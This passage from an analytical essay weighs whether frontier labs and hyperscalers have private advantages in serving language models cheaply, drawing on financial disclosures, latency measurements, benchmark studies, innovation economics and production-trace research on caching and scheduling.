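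Profit margins would help to estimate m, and Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing have made some public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The main cause was compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity reserved for years. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic's serving software could have improved over the same period even though the margin fell.

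A company-wide margin also mixes serving with training. Sacra, which analyses private companies, puts Anthropic's revenue at 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure spending in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. It warns that this ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than customers' requests. The ratio can still help check other estimates, such as PitchBook's (2026), which used compute data to put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Even if all of that quarter's compute and infrastructure spending had gone to serving, 52% of revenue would have been left. Either the estimate was too low or other costs of revenue made up the difference.

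OpenAI's accounts have a different problem, because what OpenAI pays for a token depends heavily on its contracts with Microsoft and may include some profit for Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports from leaked audited figures that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that about 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

### Leaks and interviews

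In mid-2026 The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues they could cut the cost of inference by more than half. They had applied newly discovered optimisations to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point that service needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia GPUs. The story has one source, an unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions, and the method is unknown. The Information suggests it could be quantization, KV caching, batching or sending some queries to cheaper models, all of which are public techniques. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that the earlier number of GPUs is also unknown, and that the saving may not apply to the full product.

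Public methods can generate a lot of text with a couple of hundred GPUs. In the earlier example, one H100 produces 1,340 tokens per second for 32 users, so two hundred would produce 268,000 per second, enough for about 46 million 500-token answers a day. That estimate ignores prefill and assumes constant demand, and OpenAI's model may be much larger or smaller than the one in the example. But guests can use ChatGPT only a little, so the small number of GPUs alone is not evidence of a secret technique.

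The halving of costs is more impressive, but we don't know what the costs were to begin with, so the engineers may have been pulling ahead of vLLM or catching up with it.

The same difficulty applies to savings that OpenAI announces itself. Tech Jack Solutions quotes the company as saying it cut the compute for serving "dreaming" to free users about fivefold. Dreaming is a ChatGPT feature that works out a user's preferences in the background after conversations. OpenAI could have done this by serving the feature more efficiently, running it less often, or using a smaller model.

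OpenAI engineers gave a fuller account of their methods to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo. Its article *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* describes a router that weighs how busy each machine is against whether it already holds the conversation's cache. OpenAI also uses speculative decoding, runs prefill and decode on separate machines, and tests rules for discarding cached text on production traces. All of these techniques have public counterparts. The article gives few details of how OpenAI tuned them, such as the rule it chose for discarding text or the design of its draft model, and few figures for the savings. A company could gain a lot from such tuning even if it used the same techniques as everyone else.

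Some of the improvements were ordinary fixes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stored tool definitions in a structure with no fixed order, so the same tools could appear in a different order from one prompt to the next. Whenever the order changed, the cached text after that point could not be reused. Servers with older processors were also taking about 20% longer to deliver the first token, so OpenAI moved traffic to newer ones. OpenAI decides what its engineers may describe, so ByteByteGo could easily have missed a technique that the company guards more closely. But ordinary fixes like these could also account for a good part of an unexplained saving.

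### Timing closed models from outside

Anyone with an account can measure how quickly a closed service responds, but a fast response doesn't necessarily mean the system is efficient. The operator may be using smaller batches, a smaller model, more GPUs per request or chips built for speed. Anthropic sells Claude at two speeds, so response times can differ widely even within one company.

Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by measuring how the time to first token grows with the length of the prompt. In 2026 its researchers sent 262 requests to four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra), with prompts ranging from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each prompt began with the same 2,050 or so tokens, which the provider had already cached. A unique 16-digit number came next, to prevent the provider from reusing cached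 work for the text after it. The rest of the prompt was text from Project Gutenberg's free books and an instruction to answer "OK" without thinking.

The shared opening made the measurements steadier, perhaps because it kept requests going to the same machines. For Sonnet at 100,000 tokens, it cut the typical deviation from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds. The researchers also sent short and long prompts in random order, so that a busy spell would not distort one length more than the others. They fitted the results to

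t = α + βx + γx²

where t is the time to first token in seconds and x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens. Fixed delays go into α, and work that grows in proportion to the prompt goes into β. The last term, γx², reflects ordinary full attention, where doubling the prompt quadruples the work.

The waiting times below follow from the fitted curves, with straight lines for the two Claude models.

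| Model | γ | Wait at 50,000 tokens | Wait at 850,000 tokens | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 0.9 s | 11.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 1.2 s | 18.0 s | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 s | 20.1 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

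The GPT curves clearly bend upwards, and Sonnet's is close to a straight line. Two other statistical models, which assume queueing can only add time, gave similar shapes. The shape of Opus's curve is less certain because its response times varied so much. The 95% interval for its γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7, so its curve could bend as strongly as Terra's.

Epoch AI concludes that the companies chose very different architectures and that full attention matters much less in Claude. The shape of the curve is better evidence for this than its height, since a chip twice as fast would halve both β and γ. Terra is slightly faster than Sonnet at 850,000 tokens despite the bend in its curve, perhaps because it is a smaller model or runs on more chips. But the shape can also mislead, because if Anthropic used more GPUs for longer prompts, the wait could grow linearly while the cost grew faster.

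A lab could also get a nearly straight line without a secret method. The open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use linear attention in three layers out of four, which cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. The results do suggest that frontier labs have no common stock of private methods, or at least do not all use the same ones.

Repeated measurements can also show that a company has changed something. Epoch AI later found that γ was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. The newer model took about a second longer to respond at 50,000 tokens, but was 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000. What OpenAI had changed remained unknown.

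### The search for a "secret sauce" in training

Private know-how is easier to look for in training, because benchmark scores are public and researchers can estimate how much computation went into a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each, they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the training compute C, calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Their regression was

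ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction. If models from all developers improve from one period to the next at equal compute, the regression counts that as shared progress. If one developer's models do better than others with the same compute in the same period, it counts the difference as that developer's "secret sauce". The remainder belongs to the individual model. An effect of size d is worth 10^(d/b) times as much compute. Shared progress had an effect of 0.69 and b was 0.79, so it was worth about 7.5 times the compute.

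Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Compute mattered far more for the best models, where it accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Within companies, efficiency varied 41-fold between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles.

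This is evidence of lasting differences between developers, but only weak evidence of a secret advantage at frontier labs. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest effects, about 60-fold relative to small developers. By the same conversion, OpenAI's effect is about 10-fold and Anthropic's about 9-fold, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates, so the data are compatible with no advantage. An effect also need not come from anything secret. Alibaba's Qwen team, which publishes the weights of many of its models, has an effect of about 7-fold, slightly ahead of Google's at about 6-fold. Both better data and a published technique that competitors had been slow to adopt would count as secret sauce.

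The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on these estimates and found the same general pattern. They left out reasoning models, which are especially expensive to serve because they write long chains of text before answering.

Only part of this carries over to serving. A developer that reaches the same score with a smaller model also saves on every token it serves, because the chip has fewer weights to read. In the paper's main example of progress at a fixed score, training compute fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But the number of weights fell only from 20 billion to 4 billion, so the chip reads a fifth as much weight data per token.

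The two kinds of efficiency can conflict. A company may train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run, and the extra training compute then makes the company look less efficient in the regression. The regression also omits batching, routing and cache management, so a company could halve its serving costs through them without changing the results. The dominance of compute at the frontier therefore supports the compute explanation for training the most capable models, but not for inventing better ways to serve them.

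### How good the public engines are

Outsiders can at least measure how well open models can be served. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a benchmark that tests open models on more than 1,000 chips of many types. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the version released in August 2026. That version replays 393 sessions in which the firm's staff used coding agents. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and most of the input repeats earlier turns. The benchmark varies the number of simultaneous sessions and plots throughput per GPU against the speed each user gets.

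vLLM holds up well against Nvidia's own engine. On the open model MiniMax M3, its throughput was very close to that of TensorRT-LLM at a given speed per user, and better at a given time to first token. On AMD's MI355X chip it trailed ATOM, the engine AMD makes itself, although Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs do not want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. Matching TensorRT-LLM is a demanding test, because Nvidia knows its own chips better than anyone. But Nvidia also contributes to vLLM, so the result is weak evidence about engines that no outsider has seen.

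The recent improvements to public engines are more informative. Developers have used the benchmark to guide dozens of changes. One change to SGLang's scheduling raised output throughput by 141% in a test with a DeepSeek model, although the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A change to ATOM raised the share of prompt text that it could reuse from 5.6% to 96%. Some public engines were evidently still losing a lot of performance on long coding sessions in 2026. A lab that had served such sessions at scale for a year and fixed these problems early could have had a large lead without using any technique that a specialist would call new. Together with the OpenAI engineers' account, this makes a lead in timing and tuning more plausible than a lead in undisclosed techniques, though both remain possible.

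Nobody outside the labs can put Claude or GPT on the same chart, because the benchmark requires the number of GPUs behind each result, which the labs keep private. Outsiders also cannot run the closed models on vLLM to compare the software alone. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, but this relies on an outside estimate of those models' size. In August the benchmark also did not yet cover TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

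Even the unit of measurement differs between developers, because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Anthropic keeps its tokenizer proprietary, and its servers also add text that users never see. SemiAnalysis therefore had to pad its recorded prompts to approximate the lengths that Anthropic's servers had processed.

For a fair comparison, a company would have to run an open model on its private engine and disclose the hardware. LMetric came close by testing a public engine and a production scheduler side by side, and DeepSeek has published details of how it serves its own open models.

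## The cost incentive: what a saving is worth to a large operator

Outsiders can rarely see which methods a large operator has developed, but they can estimate what a new one would be worth to it. Premise 2 is that frontier labs and hyperscalers gain the most from cheaper serving because they spend the most on it.

Suppose an operator's annual serving bill is B, and a research project that costs C finds a method that cuts the bill by a fraction s. In the first year, the operator's private return is

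s × B − C

If the project costs $30 million and the bill is $5 billion, the operator breaks even if it saves 0.6%. A university group that spends $500,000 a year on compute would save $3,000 with the same method. At $2 per GPU-hour, the saving frees about 1,700 of the operator's 285,000 GPUs and about a sixth of one GPU for the university group.

The method is worth just as much to society if the university group finds it. Once the group publishes it and operators with combined bills of $5 billion adopt it, those operators save the same $30 million a year, minus installation costs. The group gets only its $3,000 and any benefit the paper brings to its members' careers.

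Small operators have the same problem as the university. A thousand of them with bills of $5 million each would together save as much as the large company, but each would save only $30,000, so none would pay for the project alone. Research that would help small operators such as hospitals and schools could therefore easily go undone.

### How large the bills are

Companies report their total compute spending but seldom how much of it goes to serving. Sacra, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. The third quarter came to $9.9 billion, or nearly $40 billion at an annual rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026,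 according to Epoch AI. All these figures include training and research.

The best available split of Anthropic's compute spending is for 2025. Epoch AI broke down the costs of three developers, using The Information's reporting on Anthropic's own projections. A chart of the data by Voronoi shows Anthropic spending $2.7 billion on inference, about 40% of its compute spending, and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on inference at a rate of almost $16 billion a year. The share could easily have changed, since revenue grew so much in between.

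Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that inference makes up about two thirds of AI compute across the industry, up from a third in 2023. Activant is an investor with a financial interest in this trend. Its figure can be consistent with Anthropic's 40%, because many companies serve models without training any.

| Operator | Annual serving bill | Value of a 0.6% saving | Saving that repays $30 million in a year |
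|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $10 million | $60,000 | None is large enough |
| MiniMax | $40 million | $240,000 | 75% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $16 million | 1.1% |
| Operator in the example | $5 billion | $30 million | 0.6% |
| Anthropic, late 2026, if 40% of compute is serving | $16 billion | $94 million | 0.2% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers of well-known open models, and their bills have probably grown since Epoch AI collected the data. On these figures, though, Z.ai could not recover $30 million even by cutting its serving costs to zero. Only a handful of very large operators have the incentive to run a project of that size, and most AI companies are closer in this respect to the university group than to Anthropic.

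Hyperscalers have a less clear incentive to cut serving costs than frontier labs do. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a hyperscaler that rents out a GPU by the hour earns the same rent however efficiently the tenant uses it, and the tenant keeps any saving. Hyperscalers gain directly only from savings on the models they serve themselves.

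Contracts can also mean that the company able to reduce a compute bill is not the one paying it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to some of the labs' models through their own clouds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales, while OpenAI, before 2026, took 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If OpenAI had developed a more efficient method, its cloud partner would have kept the savings on those sales.

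Long contracts complicate the formula further. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. A company cannot hand back capacity that it has promised to pay for, so a better method gives it spare GPUs rather than cash. But Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute spending, on short-term capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, identifies this as the reason for its loss. The company could give up that expensive capacity first, and then a 0.6% saving in GPUs would cut the bill by more than 0.6%.

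### Why the gain grows with output

Economists studied the reward for cost-cutting inventions long before anyone served a language model. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, imagined an industry in which every unit costs c to make and an invention lowers the cost to c′. Producers compete, so the price is also c. The inventor licenses the method to all of them and can charge up to c − c′ per unit, because at any higher fee they would stay with the old method. For a modest invention, the inventor charges the full difference and earns

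(c − c′) × the industry's output

This is s × B again, except that B is now the whole industry's bill.

Arrow compared this inventor with a monopolist that makes its own inventions. A monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, so it has fewer units on which to save. Suppose customers buy 300 − 100p million units at a price of p dollars, and the invention lowers the unit cost from $1 to $0.90. Competing producers sell 200 million units, so the inventor can earn $20 million. A monopolist sells 100 million units at $2 before the invention and 105 million at $1.95 afterwards, so its profit rises by only $10.25 million.

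This only partly supports premise 2. The reward does grow with output, but it depends on the output of everyone who licenses the method, whoever invented it. In Arrow's model, a university group that could license its method to the whole industry would therefore have more to gain than any single company.

An operator's size matters when inventors cannot license their methods, and Arrow doubted that they usually could. His model leaves out this difficulty, but the rest of his paper explains it. Using a method partly reveals it, and staff who change jobs take it with them. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth without learning it, and once they have learned it, they no longer need to pay for it.

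Arrow also showed that the inventor never earns more than society gains. If the invention in the example were free to all, competition would lower the price to $0.90 and customers would gain $20.5 million, slightly more than the inventor could have charged. Arrow concluded that private companies will spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that governments and other bodies that do not seek profit should pay for some of it. This is the university group's position in the $30 million example.

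Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, argue more directly that size is an advantage. They distinguish process innovations, which are cheaper or better ways to make something, from new products. They assume that a process innovation is harder to sell on its own than a new product, and that it leads to less growth for the company. The return on process research then depends heavily on how much the company already produces.

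In *Do Large Firms Pursue More Process Innovation?*, Koo and Cozzarin (2021) restate the model, including its assumption that companies cannot license process innovations. A company with output q applies a better process to all q units. It sells a new product to a fraction h of its existing buyers and gains K units of sales and licences from new buyers, for a total of hq + K. Doubling q doubles the gain from the process but less than doubles the gain from the product. The model therefore predicts that larger companies devote a larger share of their research to processes.

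The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Koo and Cozzarin tested it on 5,077 observations of Canadian manufacturers from surveys in 2009 and 2012. They found the pattern across manufacturing as a whole but only weakly within individual industries, which is where the model applies. Several earlier tests had found no systematic pattern, and one had found the opposite. The average company in the Canadian data had sales of about $33 million, so the results may also be weak evidence about a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute.

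Some of these assumptions fit serving poorly. Small companies can sell better serving, at least as a finished product. Activant Capital reports that Microsoft, which could afford to build its own inference platform, added one from the hosting company Fireworks to its cloud in March 2026. The founders of vLLM and SGLang have started companies around their engines, raising $150 million and $100 million respectively. A small team with a good method can therefore earn money on other people's tokens, as in Arrow's model, but it has to build and support a whole system to do so.

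Cheaper serving can also bring growth, contrary to what Cohen and Klepper assume about process improvements in general. An operator short of GPUs can use the ones it frees to serve customers it would otherwise turn away. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its total compute spending. At that ratio, $5 billion of serving costs corresponds to at least $8.6 billion of revenue, so 0.6% more capacity could bring in about $52 million instead of saving $30 million. When GPUs are short, the gain from size is therefore larger than Cohen and Klepper's model implies.

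*Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's comparison also assumes that the monopolist is secure and does not fear that a rival will invent the method first. Frontier labs are not that secure. Anthropic lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts in one quarter, which suggests that competition is already passing some of the savings to customers. An operator in a price war keeps less of each saving, but it will fall behind its rivals if it makes no savings.

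### What Google saved on Gemini prompts

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed account of one large operator's progress. The researchers, all at Google, measured the electricity that machines serving the Gemini app used during normal operation. They included the processors and memory that support the accelerators, idle machines kept ready for a rush, and the data centre's cooling and power losses.

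The team then divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it handled. They ranked the models by this figure, ordered all the text prompts by the rank of the model that served them, and found the model that served the middle prompt. They report that model's average energy per prompt as the energy of the median prompt.

In May 2025 the figure was 0.24 watt-hours. Accelerators used 0.14 of this, supporting processors and memory 0.06, and idle machines and data-centre overhead 0.02 each. A year earlier the figure was 33 times as high, about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to model improvements and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier, which multiply to about 32 and match the total apart from rounding.

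Under "model improvements," the paper describes mixture-of-experts designs, quantization, speculative decoding, and training small models to imitate larger ones, but it doesn't report how much each contributed. The 23-fold figure could therefore include both a new serving method and a switch to a smaller model.

Using the median also matters, because it can fall much more than the average. Imagine an app with two models, one using 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and the other 4. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls 20-fold even though neither model has changed, while the average falls by only 17%. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened at Google, but Gemini's average energy per prompt may not have fallen 33-fold.

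Electricity is also a small part of the cost of serving. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, which costs about seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting the GPU costs $2 an hour. Machine time is a better guide to cost, and the paper has indirect evidence that it fell. One category of emissions, most of which come from manufacturing the hardware, fell 36-fold per prompt. The researchers spread the manufacturing emissions over the hours each machine works, and they attribute the fall to fewer machine-hours per prompt. The hardware cost per prompt therefore probably fell a great deal as well.

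The 1.4-fold improvement, the part closest to scheduling and routing, on its own cuts energy per prompt by 29%. If costs fell by the same proportion, an operator with a $5 billion bill would save $1.4 billion a year, nearly fifty times the cost of the $30 million project. Evidently, even a very experienced operator could still find savings far above the break-even point in 2024. Google also had the advantage of controlling the models, which accounted for most of the reduction.

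### More effort does not guarantee a discovery

A large potential gain explains why a company would try hard, but not why it would succeed. Arrow wrote that nobody can fully predict the results of research from what goes into it, and suspected that individual talent matters much more than the firm.

Large companies may even be less productive at research. *Big firms have different incentives*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, reviews evidence that large companies get fewer and more incremental innovations for each research dollar. In one study it describes, inventors who joined large, established firms produced 6% fewer patent applications than similar inventors who joined young firms, and earned 13% more. But patents are a poor measure of cost-cutting innovation. In a 1994 survey of manufacturing laboratories, only 23% of respondents considered patents effective for protecting processes, compared with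 35% for products.

Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, show that a large company can have an advantage in R&D even if its R&D productivity is low. It can apply each result to more output, so it has reason to continue research that a smaller company would abandon. It can also afford more failures. If each $30 million project has a one-in-ten chance of working, a company spends an average of $300 million per success. To cover that, the success has to save 6% of a $5 billion bill, or about 2% of a $16 billion bill. Arrow similarly argued that a corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurance company.

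In serving, the objection is strongest for new ideas. Companies working alone published only two of the eight main techniques, despite having the most to gain. Tuning is more predictable, because an operator that tests fifty rules for discarding cached text will probably find one that beats its current rule. On a large bill, a 1% improvement pays for a lot of testing. The cost incentive therefore explains a lead in tuning better than it explains a lead in invention.

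### Waiting for free methods

A company could also save its research money and wait for someone else to publish. vLLM is free, and Mo counts more than 2,000 contributors to it. If a free method will arrive in d years, developing it now is worth only

s × B × d − C

With a six-month wait, the 0.6% saving is worth $15 million on the $5 billion bill, so the $30 million project loses money. It would have to save 1.2% to break even.

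Waiting for open-source software to catch up is expensive when the gap is larger. Activant Capital's industry contacts put the advantage of custom serving software over open-source software at about 10% for standard models, and more for models that customers have adapted. This estimate is second-hand and describes hosting companies rather than frontier labs. But a 10% saving on a $5 billion annual bill would be worth $500 million a year, so a $30 million project that achieved it would pay for itself in about three weeks.

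But such advantages can disappear quickly. When FlashAttention-3 came out for the H100, it reached 60% of the chip's theoretical peak on long texts, while Nvidia's own library reached 32%. On the next generation of chips, the figures were 72% and 55%, and Nvidia soon closed the gap by adopting the same techniques. An operator that waited would have received most of the benefit from Nvidia for free.

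But even free methods take work to apply. An engine's outside developers cannot tune it for a model that the model's owner has not released, so the owner has to employ people who can. Activant reports that specialists in low-level GPU code increasingly work in bursts, with about two weeks of frantic optimisation after each new model design. A large operator can employ such a team and still use whatever is free, while a smaller company is often better off waiting for free methods to appear.

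### Cost-cutting in a fast-growing business

Fast-growing companies might have better uses for their engineers than pursuing a 0.6% saving, which looks trivial next to their revenue growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third.

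Customers' habits strengthen this objection. Activant Capital found that usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, depended on how capable a model was, but whether a cheaper model could do the same job made no measurable difference. Making a model more capable may therefore bring in more money than making it cheaper. OpenRouter carries only 5 to 10% of the world's tokens and attracts many start-ups, so larger customers may behave differently. But if customers do ignore price, an operator can cut its costs, leave its prices unchanged and keep the whole saving.

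Because compute is scarce, greater efficiency also lets an operator grow. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), compute is getting much cheaper as chips and software improve, but usage is rising even faster, so total spending is still increasing.

Growth also raises the future value of a saving. If a $5 billion serving bill grows fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's total compute spending has, a method that saves $30 million this year will save $120 million next year, provided it still works with the new models and chips.

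The objection is stronger for earlier years. The bills were much smaller in 2022 and 2023, when researchers published PagedAttention and most of the other main techniques, and a lab racing to launch its first products had good reason to put efficiency second. The universities' strong record from that period is therefore weak evidence about how much companies will discover with today's incentives.

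### Why companies publish savings they could keep

A company can publish a method that saves it a lot of money and still keep the saving on its own bill. It gives up only its advantage over competitors, which can be worth very little. Google published multi-query attention and speculative decoding before it launched its own chatbot, when it had few language-model customers to lose.

Companies may not be able to keep their methods secret for long anyway. Arrow's points about departing staff and about methods being revealed through use apply to serving, and Activant notes that competitors can reverse-engineer low-level GPU code once a company ships it. Reverse-engineering is less of a risk for a frontier lab that runs its code only on its own servers. If a method is likely to leak within a year, a company that publishes it gives up at most a year's advantage, and the recognition its researchers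 earn may help it hire others.

Some companies profit directly from making other people's serving cheaper. Nvidia gives away software that makes its GPUs more attractive to buy. Inferact builds its business on vLLM, so it needs vLLM to be popular. Even an operator with no such product can save on maintenance by contributing its changes to a public engine, because its engineers would otherwise have to fit those changes into each new version themselves.

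Companies can also publish a result without the method. Elsworth and colleagues had good reason to publicise their figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, since many outside estimates were much higher. They named the general techniques behind the reduction, most of which were already public, but a competitor could not rebuild Google's system from their paper.

As serving bills grow, companies have more to lose by publishing ways to cut them. By the earlier estimate of Anthropic's serving bill, a method that saves 10% would now save the company about $1.6 billion a year, and a competitor of the same size would gain as much from reading the paper. That could be one reason why no author from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears on the fifteen serving papers at OSDI in 2026. Those companies could also have sent their work elsewhere, or had none that the conference would accept.

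## Insider access: workloads, models, hardware and operating experience

A company with a large serving bill has a reason to look for savings, but it also has to know where to look. Premise 3 is that frontier labs and hyperscalers have access that outsiders lack. Four kinds matter for serving research: production traces, model designs before release, hardware before release, and experience of failures.

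Each kind of access helps with different discoveries. A researcher with a production trace can look for patterns in real traffic and test new methods on them. Someone who works on a model before its release can change the design to make it cheaper to serve. Programmers with early hardware can write software for a chip before it goes on sale. People who run a service see failures that reveal weaknesses benchmarks miss.

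Most of the public evidence comes from Alibaba, Microsoft and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less of it, and their traffic may be quite different.

### What real traffic looks like

Researchers without a production trace usually build a workload with text from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They generate the arrival times with a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate.

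*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual synthetic workloads with 3.54 billion real requests sent to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. The team, from Peking University and Alibaba, concluded that the synthetic workloads are misleadingly easy to serve.

Real requests often come in bursts. Engineers measure burstiness by dividing the standard deviation of the time between requests by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson process and higher for bursty traffic. Suppose a service receives 50 requests per second on average. With Poisson arrivals, the number in any one second has a standard deviation of about 7. If the ratio is 2, the standard deviation is about 14, and the operator needs more spare machines for the busy seconds.

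Xiang and colleagues traced much of the variation to a few clients. For one of Alibaba's smaller models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. The largest clients sent more requests in some hours than in others, but each client's requests otherwise stayed much the same. When a client that sends long prompts gets busy, the service has to handle more requests and longer ones at the same time. A workload that draws texts and arrival times separately doesn't reproduce this link between the number of requests and their length.

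Poisson arrivals are sometimes a reasonable assumption. They fitted the traffic to two reasoning models quite well, partly because many requests came from conversations in which a person paused between turns. Individual clients also had less influence on this traffic. For the larger model, the ten biggest of 25,913 clients sent only half the requests.

The team also built a workload generator, ServeGen, which imitates clients one by one and then merges their requests. To see how much the choice of workload matters, they took ten minutes of real traffic containing 30,000 requests and estimated how many copies of a 14-billion-weight model would be enough to serve it. Each copy ran on vLLM and two Nvidia A100 GPUs. In one test, 99% of first tokens had to arrive within 2.25 seconds and 99% of later ones within half a second of the token before.

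The estimate from the synthetic workload was 12 copies, half of what the real traffic needed. The estimate from ServeGen was 25, which was 4% too many. The synthetic workload gave too low an estimate even though it had the same overall rate and mix of lengths as the real traffic, which an outsider relying on ShareGPT would not know. However, the result comes from a single ten-minute period and one of several latency targets. ServeGen probably also benefited from sampling the real clients behind the traffic, as it did in the team's accuracy tests.

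An unrealistic workload can also make the wrong design look best. In a second experiment, Xiang and colleagues ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs and varied how many machines ran each. Two prefill and six decode instances worked best with ServeGen's traffic under two of three latency targets, but that split looked worse than others with the synthetic traffic. Researchers can rent more GPUs if they underestimate how many they need, but choosing the wrong design may lead them to publish a method that is useless in production.

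Still, synthetic workloads were enough for at least one major advance. Kwon's team tested PagedAttention on ShareGPT and another public dataset, with Poisson arrivals. The technique handles unpredictable answer lengths, which occur in any realistic set of conversations. Production traces matter more for scheduling, routing and capacity planning, where the best choice depends on which users send which requests, and when.

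### How often requests reuse the KV cache

ServeGen leaves out prefix reuse because studying it requires the content of requests, and Alibaba has promised its customers confidentiality. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, partly got around this in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*. In their traces, software had replaced every four tokens with a scrambled code. Identical text produced identical codes, so the researchers could see when two prompts began the same way without reading either.

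One trace came from consumer services such as chatbots, and the other from businesses that call the model through their own programs. With unlimited storage, 62% of cache blocks in the consumer trace and 54% in the business trace could have been reused from earlier requests. Studies using synthetic data had reported more than 80%. The engine would therefore have to compute 38% or 46% of the blocks during prefill, about twice the 20% it would compute at an 80% reuse rate. A researcher who relied on the synthetic figure would greatly overestimate how much computation a cache saves.

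In the business trace, 97% of the reuse came from single-turn requests, probably because programs attach the same instructions to every call. Earlier work had concentrated on conversations, in which each turn repeats the previous ones. Different users almost never shared cached text, even though many could have copied their instructions from the same public libraries.

The team used these patterns to design a new rule for discarding blocks when memory runs out. The standard rule discards the least recently used (LRU) blocks first. But a user on the tenth turn of a conversation is more likely to return than one who has asked a single question, even if both have been silent equally long. The new rule groups requests by type and turn number, and fits a curve to how soon each group has recently reused its blocks. It discards the blocks with the lowest estimated chance of reuse. In a tie, it keeps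 blocks from the beginning of a prompt, since later blocks can't be reused without them.

On the production traces, the rule improved cache hits by 3.9% and cut mean response times by up to 41.4% compared with standard rules. The gains were largest when the cache was small. The idea is simple, but nobody could have fitted those curves to ShareGPT, which doesn't record when requests arrived.

### Changing the model to suit the server

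A model's designers can also reduce how much cache it needs. Grouped-query attention does this by having several attention heads share keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced in its V2 model in May 2024, gives each head its own keys and values without storing them in the cache.

For each token, the model multiplies its internal representation h by a learned matrix to produce a much shorter vector c, called the latent. Two more matrices can turn the latent back into keys and values:

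c = W_D h, k = W_K c, v = W_V c

The engine caches only c. Rebuilding every earlier key at each decode step would take a lot of arithmetic, but the engine can avoid it. Attention compares the newest token's query q with an earlier key k by multiplying them, and

qᵀk = qᵀ(W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q)ᵀ c

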